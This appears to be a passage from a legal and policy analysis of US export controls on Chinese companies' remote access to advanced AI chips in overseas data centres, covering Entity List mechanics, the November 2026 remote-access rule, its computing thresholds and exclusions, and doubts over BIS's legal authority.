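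If a Beijing tenant says it is training a general-purpose chatbot, the data centre operator can see how many chips are running but usually cannot see who will use the model a year later. BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", so an operator could not ignore a tenant that said it worked for the Joint Staff Department, but few tenants would disclose such work. The guidance was also about training, so it did not address Chinese companies that rented chips only to run finished models.

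BIS also left the legal status of a lease unclear. The second situation refers to a "transferee" of chips already in a data centre, but BIS did not say whether that term covers a tenant who never touches the chips. Even so, this wording was the closest BIS came before November 2026 to treating the use of installed chips as a transfer.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the guidance documents issued that day were not regulations but raised the standard of checking that BIS expected from industry. In practice, they made it harder for companies to plead ignorance. BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons programmes, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A listing could cut a Singaporean operator off from new Nvidia servers,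 which could be worse for it than a fine.

### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names particular companies, so a supplier does not have to decide whether a customer is military. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides which companies to list, with members from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee needs a majority to add a company but unanimity to remove one, according to BIS's rule listing the Beijing AI developer Zhipu. One department can therefore block a removal. A company can be listed for conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy, whether or not that conduct is military.

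Suppliers need a licence to sell goods to a listed company, and BIS is likely to refuse it, as BusinessLIVE's *Dozens more Chinese entities added to US export blacklist, including Inspur units* (2025) explains. The requirement usually covers every item subject to the EAR, including items that anyone else in China could buy without a licence.

A listing restricts deliveries of items, however, and by the reasoning of BIS's 2009 letter to a cloud company, a tenant that receives only computing time has not received an item. An operator with a listed tenant still had less room for error, because sending the tenant even ordinary proprietary American software could be an unlicensed export.

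The conditions that BIS attached to H200 sales to China in January 2026 suggest that it did not think putting a company on the Entity List was enough to prevent remote use. Applicants must confirm that nobody will give remote access to companies on the list, military end users or military-intelligence end users. BIS would have had less need for that condition if listing already prevented such access, though agencies sometimes repeat existing prohibitions for clarity.

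Companies have also avoided the list's restrictions through their subsidiaries. Before September 2025, a company's listing did not cover its legally separate, unlisted subsidiaries. The Commerce Department listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server and cloud company, in 2023. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. One subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, changed its registered address to a site about two kilometres from its parent. The department listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025 for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military.

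BIS tried to solve this problem in general with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own by at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. Stakes are added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company in which two listed companies hold 30 and 20 per cent, which the rule covers. The rule does not cover a company in which a listed company owns only 49 per cent, even if the listed company appoints most of the board, because control without ownership does not count.

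The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce with China. The Federal Register notice provided for the rule to return automatically a year later, but on 9 November 2026, the last day of the suspension, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that the new date matches the extended truce, so the rule's future may depend on trade negotiations. Its return would change little for advanced AI chips, because the 2023 headquarters rule already covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups. The Affiliates Rule also would not make renting access to chips count as a delivery of them.

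### The Pentagon's list

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of a 2021 defence act. To be listed, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and the Pentagon must assess it as contributing to China's military or defence industrial base (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*).

A company on the Pentagon's list cannot win US defence contracts, and it may lose research funding and worry investors. But the list is not an export control. Nvidia does not need an additional licence to supply a company just because that company is on the list, and a data centre operator may rent to it on the same terms as before.

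The Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, bringing the total to 188, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The Pentagon said it added the three because they were affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology and industrial sectors. Such an affiliation is a much looser tie to the military than a contract with the army.

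### Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance

If military ties had decided who could rent chips, these three companies should have had very different access. The table compares their legal status.

| Company | Listing | Buying advanced AI chips for its own site in Singapore | Renting the same chips from a Singaporean operator before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List since January 2025 | Needed a licence under both the Entity List and the 2023 headquarters rule | No clear licence requirement, but more risk for the operator |
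| Alibaba | Section 1260H list since June 2026 | Needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters rule | No clear licence requirement |
| ByteDance | No known military listing | Needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters rule | No clear licence requirement |

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, has the clearest official military designation. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* quotes the Commerce Department as saying that Zhipu and the others listed with it "advance China's military modernization" through AI research. The listing covered ten entities in the Zhipu group.

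Zhipu was still on the US blacklist in December 2026, when CNN reported that it seemed to depend heavily on Nvidia chips. According to UDN's *CNN：中企名列美國黑名單 疑仍靠輝達晶片訓練AI模型*, a Taiwanese summary of the report, the intelligence company Tesari used Chinese corporate records to connect Zhipu to Capital Online, a Chinese cloud company that names Nvidia as the supplier of most of its computing chips. Zhipu stated in its 2025 share prospectus that it had bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. Both accounts can be true if Zhipu rents the chips instead of buying them.

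Tesari's head of intelligence, Brian Andersen, told CNN he could see no lawful way for a company like Zhipu to use or hold such technology. That seems too strong. A cloud company could have bought its chips lawfully before the controls tightened and then rented them to Zhipu, or Zhipu could have rented chips from an operator in a third country.

There is also some evidence that Zhipu was counting on chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the November 2026 rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027. The rule would be unlikely to have that effect unless Zhipu still needed overseas computing power nearly two years after its listing. The article relies on one unnamed person, who also blamed part of the delay on American companies' efforts to stop others from training on their models' answers.

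When an earlier version of the Pentagon's list appeared briefly in February 2026, a spokesman said Alibaba was neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026). In June, Avcıoğlu described Alibaba's designation as a possible precursor to export restrictions, which implies that the company was not then on the Entity List. The company had been renting chips in Southeast Asia before the designation, and the designation did not make that unlawful.

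Avcıoğlu does not name ByteDance among the leading AI companies on the Pentagon's list. ByteDance was probably not on the Entity List either, since Nvidia publicly approved of the Malaysian cluster planned for it in March 2026. But having no military listing did not help ByteDance buy chips for its own sites abroad. BIS's January 2026 policy offered case-by-case review for H200s going to customers in China, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. ByteDance therefore had a better chance of approval for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Johor.

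### Can civilian and military AI be separated?

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of making private companies and the armed forces work together. The Pentagon argues that this policy lets Beijing draw on almost any major company in practice, so a firm with no military contracts today may still be a military resource. In 2025 the Pentagon said the Chinese military was seeking technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities", as CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies* reports.

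For some companies, the evidence of military ties goes beyond a general policy. The Commerce Department linked the Inspur subsidiaries to specific work on military supercomputers. It listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, for developing large models and chips to support military modernisation. A US House committee reported in November 2026 that people connected with Chinese military hacking units had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, according to UDN. These findings all come from the US government, which is a party to the rivalry, and the visits do not show what anyone supplied. Contracts and research papers would be better evidence.

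The argument that the two can be separated starts with the Pentagon's criterion, which requires little. Affiliation with an industry ministry is very weak evidence of what a company sells, and a test of whether Beijing could call on a company would cover nearly every large firm in China. The Chinese embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Political decisions may also have affected the list. The Pentagon published a February version that dropped the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. It restored both companies in June. The list is therefore a poor measure of how military a company is.

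US policy has assumed that civilian customers can be separated from military ones. The conditions for H200 sales allow civilian customers in China to use the chips if suppliers and data centres screen out military customers. Applicants must name the intended remote users from China and several other countries, and a data centre that rents out the chips may not pass on trained model weights to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. These rules make sense only if BIS believes that a Chinese data centre can tell the two kinds of customer apart and will report them honestly.

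The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Pentagon's. Some Chinese AI organisations appear to have worked for the military, and others could be made to, but this does not mean that all of them do. The practical difficulty with overseas data centres is that training creates a general-purpose product. The same weights can be used to answer a shopper's question or help an intelligence analyst, and if a company publishes them, anyone can download them. UDN reports that a hacking tool called Artex uses several AI models, including Zhipu's, and that American officials suspect the tool was involved in attacks on federal agencies. Even if they are right, that would not show that Zhipu served the hackers, because people can use a model without being its developer's customers.

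### From military use to headquarters

The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty. Under its new section 744.24, the licence requirement depends on whether the company receiving the computing power, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Above the rule's threshold, an operator needs a licence to serve both ByteDance and Zhipu, and the requirement now applies even if the operator doesn't know what a model is for.

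It is much easier to check where a company is headquartered than how a model will be used, but the headquarters test also covers companies with no military customers. Military ties could affect whether BIS grants the licence. Lin reports that BIS will review requests from existing operators case by case. Below the threshold, operators and their American staff must still consider the older rules on weapons and military intelligence.

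## What does the November 2026 rule require, and what does it leave out?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, equivalent to 758 H100s. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts renting that much to such a company. A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is American. The rule does not restrict smaller rentals abroad or rentals of any size inside the United States.

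Both requirements come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. Companies must comply with such a rule once it takes effect, and the agency takes comments afterwards and may then amend it. The comment period for this rule closes on 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

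BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Shared drafting may also make the rule harder to interpret, since BIS will have to answer questions about language that others wrote.

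### Who needs a licence, and for which chips

The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control, so the need for a licence depends on an item's intended use as well as its destination. It applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item in-country with knowledge that it is destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than the threshold amount to restricted customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, the same test as in the 2023 headquarters rule. The D:5 group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

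According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers the chips in entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory supplied separately), the servers in entry 4A090, and related items in entries ending in ".z". The ".z" entries include products that meet the same performance thresholds but that the EAR classify elsewhere, often because they contain encryption. The rule also covers associated software and technology. Since 2023, the main part of entry 3A090 has covered data centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, far above both thresholds.

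BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips. Such a chip made in Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR whether it is going to Norway or Shanghai.

BIS also removed an exemption that foreign server makers might have used. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster note that companies cannot rely on this exemption when they know the product is intended for a restricted data centre use.

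"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability, and is assessed as of the time of the transaction. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular items need a licence, which removes any argument about what the company knew.

Whoever supplies the hardware or holds it afterwards has to apply, not the Chinese customer. This includes foreign companies with no American owners or staff.

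### The threshold in numbers

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. The aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips. For 757 H100s it is 11,984,824, just under the limit, and one more chip takes the total over it. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 because its extra memory does not count towards TPP.

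Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, under the name GB200. Each rack has a TPP of about 2,592,000, or 36,000 per chip, so five racks exceed the threshold. Published ratings vary a little with the configuration, but four racks would stay within the limit as long as each had a TPP of no more than 3,000,000.

| Computing power rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
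|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| Four GB200 racks (288 chips) | 10,368,000 | No |
| Five GB200 racks (360 chips) | 12,960,000 | Yes |
| The 4,000 H100s in the earlier Singapore example | 63,328,000 | Yes, about 5 times over |
| 500 GB200 racks, the size of the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia | 1,296,000,000 | Yes, 108 times over |

The large leases that made overseas data centres important to Chinese developers are all far above the threshold. The threshold is also stricter than the small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, which allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, although that exemption applied to chips shipped to a buyer and the threshold applies to the computing power a restricted customer can use.

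Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not limit how long a rental lasts. A customer may use 757 H100s for an afternoon or for five years. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the assumption used earlier for training, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Training a leading model from scratch below the threshold is therefore impractical, but a customer could still train a smaller model, adjust an existing one or run a finished one for its own customers.

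The threshold also applies whatever the computing is for. BIS says it wants to limit computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s only for inference still exceeds the threshold. In this respect the new rule is broader than the AI Diffusion Rule's certificate for allied buyers, which covered only the largest training runs.

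### Are two Chinese customers added together?

Suppose an operator rents 600 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to an unrelated one. The first customer has access to 9,499,200 TPP and the second to 4,749,600. Each is below the threshold, but their total of 14,248,800 is above it.

BIS's explanation of the rule can be read either way on whether the operator must combine its two customers' computing power. Its description of the operative paragraph, section 744.24(a)(1), refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. On that wording, the operator compares each customer with the threshold separately and needs no licence. But the summary, and the remarks on later changes of use and on existing providers, refer to significant volumes supplied to "companies", which could require the operator to add the two customers' volumes together.

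The same difference appears in law firms' accounts. National Law Review and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe access provided to "a company", whereas Morrison Foerster write "companies".

The singular reading seems somewhat better. It comes from the passage where BIS describes the legal test, and people often use a plural when they are only describing a type of case. It also fits the purpose of the rule, since two unrelated companies with 600 and 300 chips cannot combine them to train one model. But an operator that relied on this reading would be taking a risk. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest, and this advice treats those customers as a single group. The firm also says companies should send BIS comments on how the rule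 adds up computing power.

The case for adding the two customers' computing power together is much stronger if they have the same ultimate parent. If it were counted separately, a Chinese group could divide one large order among several subsidiaries and keep each below the limit. The phrase "to or for" probably prevents that, because computing power rented by a subsidiary can be for its parent's benefit.

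### Linked data centres and intermediaries

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between several buildings, because BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres" as if it were in one place. If an operator rents the same Beijing company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Batam, each site provides 7,916,000 TPP and the two together provide 15,832,000. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the sites are linked.

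Morrison Foerster describe linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole, while Katten use "or" instead of "and". If a link requires all three features, an operator could share jobs between two sites but keep separate copies of the data, and argue that the sites are not linked. If any one feature is enough, most large cloud companies' regional networks would count as single data centres. BIS evidently wants to stop operators from splitting clusters, which favours the broader reading.

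These descriptions include no provision for adding up the chips that a customer rents from separate operators with unlinked sites. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. It would have 3,500 chips in total, but spread across five places they would suit inference much better than a large training run. It is less clear whether the customer would create a link by connecting the five clusters with its own software, which an operator might not know about.

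Section 744.24 covers both direct and indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having someone else sign the lease. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s and passes the capacity on to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is giving the Shenzhen company indirect access. The rule also covers a customer that keeps control of the computing but uses it to do work for a Chinese company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models that then go to a restricted company.

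The limits of this last category are unclear. It plainly covers a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur that trains a model to order for Alibaba. Read literally, Jones Day's description could also cover a laboratory that trains a general-purpose model on 2,000 H100s and sells access to thousands of businesses, one of which is Chinese, though BIS probably did not mean it to. Under a more natural reading, coverage would depend on how much of the computing power was for the Chinese customer, but an operator would struggle to measure that share for a model that many customers use at once.

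### When chips that stay in place need a licence

Most rented chips were already installed when the rule took effect, so BIS needed a way to regulate them without waiting for another shipment. It used the EAR's concept of a transfer (in-country).

Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 to rent to European universities. The sale needs no licence, because the seller has no reason to expect Chinese customers and Norway is not one of the countries for which every shipment needs one. In June 2027 the operator agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company in Beijing. The chips stay where they are and the operator still owns them, but section 744.24 treats supplying restricted customers above the threshold as a separate end use. Beginning that supply therefore changes the chips' end use, and BIS regards the change as a transfer for which the operator must first have a licence.

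For rentals above the threshold, this settles BIS's position on whether a lease counts as a transfer. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's older position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Selling computing power below the threshold is still generally a service outside the EAR. Whether Congress gave BIS the power to draw this line is disputed.

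The duty applies to the owner, the operator or any other party that transfers the chips. Morrison Foerster point out that this party need not have been involved in the original sale. An operator that buys second-hand servers from a bankrupt competitor therefore takes on the same obligation.

If a cloud company lets customers expand their rentals automatically, a Chinese customer that normally uses 700 H100s would cross the threshold by taking another 100 for a weekend. The short duration would not obviously help the company, since TPP does not depend on how long the chips are rented. The company would need a technical limit on the account or a licence obtained in advance.

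### Checking customers and their owners

A chip supplier in California usually has no direct knowledge of who will rent data centre capacity in Johor. The rule therefore requires the operator to check who its customers are, and the supplier to find out what those checks showed.

According to National Law Review, BIS expects a supplier that wants to show it had no knowledge of a restricted use to obtain and keep records of the operator's know-your-customer checks. These records must include whether persons in China, Macau or another D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the operator's customers. If the supplier then ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use would need BIS's permission, so the recipient cannot easily claim afterwards that it did not know about the rule.

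An operator that refuses to answer is likely to lose the sale. Export lawyers call a refusal, or an inability to provide enough information, a red flag, which is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Katten goes further and tells suppliers that in this situation "you are presumed to know of a prohibited end use". The two accounts are compatible if the supplier can overcome the presumption with other evidence. Either way, the supplier cannot treat the operator's silence as reassurance, and it risks a violation if it ships.

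The ownership checks are wider than the licence requirement. Jones Day describes the restricted customers as including companies that persons in China own or control, but BIS describes a narrower test, based on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese investor personally owns 60 per cent of an AI company that is run from Singapore and has no parent company, the operator should discover and record the stake, and the supplier should ask more questions about it. On BIS's description, though, the stake alone would not make the company a restricted customer. The hard cases will be companies that have moved their registered headquarters out of China while most of their managers and engineers stayed.

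Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, but that current contracts for computing capacity may not require anyone to tell them. An operator with such a contract would have to renegotiate with a tenant that has little reason to agree, or risk being unable to buy more chips.

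### The licence for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries

The second requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It depends on the destination, so it applies even if every user of the chips is local. The Singaporean operator in the earlier example bought 500 servers without a licence in 2024. Its supplier would need one today, even if the data centre served only Singaporean hospitals.

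BIS says these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone who could not lawfully have bought them. The requirement is therefore aimed mainly at smuggling, but it also lets BIS ask about tenants before the chips arrive, which it previously had no chance to do in the region.

A&O Shearman describes the licence requirement as covering transfers "to or within" the five countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its used servers to another Malaysian company. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns of other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

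Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt. An American cloud company and its Malaysian subsidiary can therefore both equip a data centre in Johor without this licence. The exemption depends on regular reports, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say are monthly. Katten say that the American recipients must file them, but Morrison Foerster say that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must. Morrison Foerster's account is more specific and fits the usual pattern of the EAR, in which the party making a shipment documents it. BIS has posted filing instructions and warns that they may change.

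An American company that qualifies for this exemption is still subject to section 744.24. If it rents 1,000 of its chips in Johor to Tencent, it needs a licence for that use just as a Malaysian competitor would.

### Does the United Arab Emirates have its own requirement?

The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five countries. BIS names the same five in the rule's summary and background section, and most law firms also report only five. Holland & Knight, however, also describes a new licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

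The disagreement is mostly about what counts as new. BIS first required licences for the Emirates in October 2023, when it extended the controls beyond China (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The extension covered 43 countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in November 2026, it had to restore the 2023 requirement, and Morrison Foerster confirm that it did so for the same country groups.

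Holland & Knight may be describing how BIS handled the Emirates within that restoration. BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing export controls for the country, and an exception for preapproved entities would be consistent with that. A separate provision would also make sense if the July change had changed which EAR country groups the Emirates belong to, though this is an inference. The result for a company shipping chips is much the same on either account. It needs a licence for the Emirates unless an exception applies, but not because the Emirates belong to the new group of five. Section 744.24 also applies there, as it does in every foreign country.

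### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems" from the licence requirement in section 744.24. These are the programs that choose which video a social media user sees next or which product an online shop displays. BIS says it excludes them because they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The exclusion matters a great deal to the largest Chinese tenants. Recommending videos is central to ByteDance's business, as recommending products is to Alibaba's. An operator can apparently keep renting either company thousands of chips for that work without a licence.

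The exclusion is hard to apply because it depends on what the tenant is doing, and the same H100 can be used to rank videos or train a language model. If a tenant switches from ranking videos to training a model above the threshold, the end use changes and the operator needs a licence. But an operator that rents out a whole cluster often cannot see which programs are running on it. It would have to rely on the tenant's word, contractual limits or monitoring that the tenant may refuse.

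Mixed use also raises the question of whether excluded chips count towards the threshold. Suppose ByteDance rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a language model. If the excluded chips do not count, ByteDance is using 7,916,000 TPP for restricted purposes and the operator needs no licence. If they do count, the operator is far above the threshold. The first reading fits BIS's reason for the exclusion better, but it would give tenants an incentive to describe as much of their computing as possible as recommendation. The boundary between recommendation and restricted uses is also becoming less clear, since companies can build recommender systems from the same kinds of large model that BIS wants to restrict.

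### Existing providers and the 90 days

A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies above the threshold before 19 November 2026 has 90 days from that date, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. That period is still open in early December 2026, so having a large Chinese tenant does not show that an existing provider is ignoring the rule.

The operator must obtain the licence by then, not merely apply for it. If BIS takes three months to decide, an operator that applied on the first day could still run out of time. BIS describes the consequence with the unusual phrase "future export restrictions", which suggests that an operator that continues without a licence may be unable to buy more American chips. It is less clear whether each further day of service would also be a violation that BIS could fine.

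The rule also leaves "important questions" about which arrangements get the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS refers to centres that were "providing" computing power before publication. An operator that signed a lease in October 2026 for a cluster due to open in January was not yet providing any, so on a literal reading it would need a licence before the cluster opened. An operator that was renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and now wants to rent it 5,000 has a stronger claim to the 90 days, but only for the first 1,000. BIS also claims that the 2023 headquarters rule already covered some of these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as making the prohibition retroactive. If BIS is right, some operators now have 90 days to seek permission for rentals that were already prohibited.

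Shipments have a shorter grace period of 30 days. Goods already in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old rules until about 19 December 2026. The comment period does not suspend any of these obligations.

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. A Chinese company that wants to rent chips in a third country is therefore in a better position than one that wants to buy them there, because purchases still face a presumption of denial.

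But under case-by-case review, an operator can know very little about its chances of getting a licence. BIS has stated its general concerns, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but nearly any powerful model could contribute to one of them. An operator applying in December 2026 would have little guidance on whether BIS will accept a tenant with no military ties, whether a promise to do only inference would help, or how much monitoring BIS expects. BIS's first decisions will probably show better than the text whether the rule works as a licensing system or as a ban on large rentals.

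### What remains outside the rule

The rule's largest omission is data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these things when it delivers chips to a data centre in Texas, and neither does the Texas operator when it rents the chips to a company in Beijing. BIS describes the section as applying to data centres "wherever located", but the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as one on operators of non-US data centres.

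Oddly, an American cloud company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba from its site in Johor but not, under this rule, from its site in Texas. One argument for the difference is that American authorities can inspect records and serve court orders much more easily at home. But the rule does not require anyone to report such rentals, so officials would first have to find out about them.

The rule restricts only the supply of computing power, so it does not control the models themselves either. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it deleted entry 4E091, which would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. A Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia before November 2026 can therefore still download the weights to Beijing, unless some other control applies. So can a company that trains a model below the threshold, or under a licence that sets no condition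 on the trained model.

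## Can the Commerce Department regulate computing power sold between foreign companies?

No court has decided whether BIS may require a licence when a Singaporean company rents computing power to a Chinese one. BIS has a strong legal case where the November 2026 rule covers new shipments of chips, because ECRA plainly allows controls on exports. Its case is weaker for chips that are already abroad, and weakest where an operator keeps serving a customer it had before the rule. But ECRA makes BIS's rules unusually hard to challenge, so companies may have to comply with this one for years without knowing whether all of it is lawful.

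### The government's argument

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way of making sure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". The legal argument for applying it to chips already in a foreign data centre has four premises:

1. An advanced AI chip remains subject to US export controls after it reaches another country.
2. A change in the chip's end use within that country is an in-country transfer.
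3. ECRA allows BIS to require a licence for in-country transfers, including those by foreign companies.
4. Supplying a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold is an end use of its own.

If all four are true, an operator that begins such a supply is making a transfer, and BIS may require it to have a licence.

The first premise has good support in the statute. ECRA requires the president to control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners are handling them. The mention of foreigners matters because US courts normally presume that a statute applies only within the United States. Chips made in Taiwan are a slightly harder case, since ECRA does not explicitly set out the foreign direct product rule. But BIS had used a rule of that kind for decades before 2018, and ECRA did not stop it. Other governments may object to this reach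 under international law, but a US court would apply the statute if its meaning were clear.

The second and third premises also come from the statute. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can be "transferred" without leaving its rack. The EAR already work this way for weapons. A Malaysian machine shop that bought an American machine tool to make car parts would need a licence before using it to make missile parts, even if the tool never moved.

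Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

### Is BIS regulating a chip or a service?

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that ECRA covers items, meaning commodities, software and technology. Computing time is none of these. In a 2009 letter to a cloud company, BIS called the sale of computing power a service outside its regulations, and Legal 500 reports that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

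ECRA's structure strengthens the objection. Besides the movement of items, the act lets the president control only activities of US persons that relate to listed subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. Congress therefore considered services in 2018 but gave BIS no general power over those that foreign companies sell to civilian customers. WilmerHale reads the November rule as apparently claiming that power, and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

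BIS can reply that it is regulating what happens to the chip, and that the service is only the operator's use of it. The machine tool example supports this argument, because the missile maker may also be buying only a service. But the comparison is imperfect, because the machine shop changes what its tool makes, whereas a data centre that replaces a Norwegian tenant with a Chinese one may run the same kind of program on the same chips.

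If serving a new customer counts as a new end use, BIS's power to regulate end uses has no obvious limit. BIS could, for example, require a laboratory in Bangkok that owns an American microscope to get a licence before examining samples for a client in Shanghai. BIS could respond that it has always regulated by customer as well as by purpose. But its rules on customers usually cover those who receive the item, and a company that rents computing power remotely does not receive the chips.

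New shipments avoid most of this difficulty. When Nvidia sends servers to Johor knowing that a Chinese company will use them remotely, it is exporting a commodity, and BIS may consider the intended use when deciding whether the export needs a licence. The 2009 letter is not much of an obstacle either, because it addressed the cloud provider's service, not the sale of the computer to the provider.

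The opposite problem arises when a data centre was already serving a Chinese tenant. If the operator has rented the same 4,000 chips to the same company since 2025, neither the end use nor the end user changed on 19 November 2026, so it is hard to identify a transfer for BIS to license. BIS nevertheless requires such operators to obtain a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition this licence would exempt them from. That may explain why BIS threatens them only with "future export restrictions". BIS can refuse to license the next shipment of chips whether or not it has power over the current lease. That threat may be enough to make an operator comply if it plans to expand.

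The 2009 letter does not bind BIS permanently. It interpreted the regulations under an earlier legal framework, and an agency may change its regulations if the statute allows. The letter matters more as evidence of what people understood "export" and "transfer" to mean when Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

### The Remote Access Security Act

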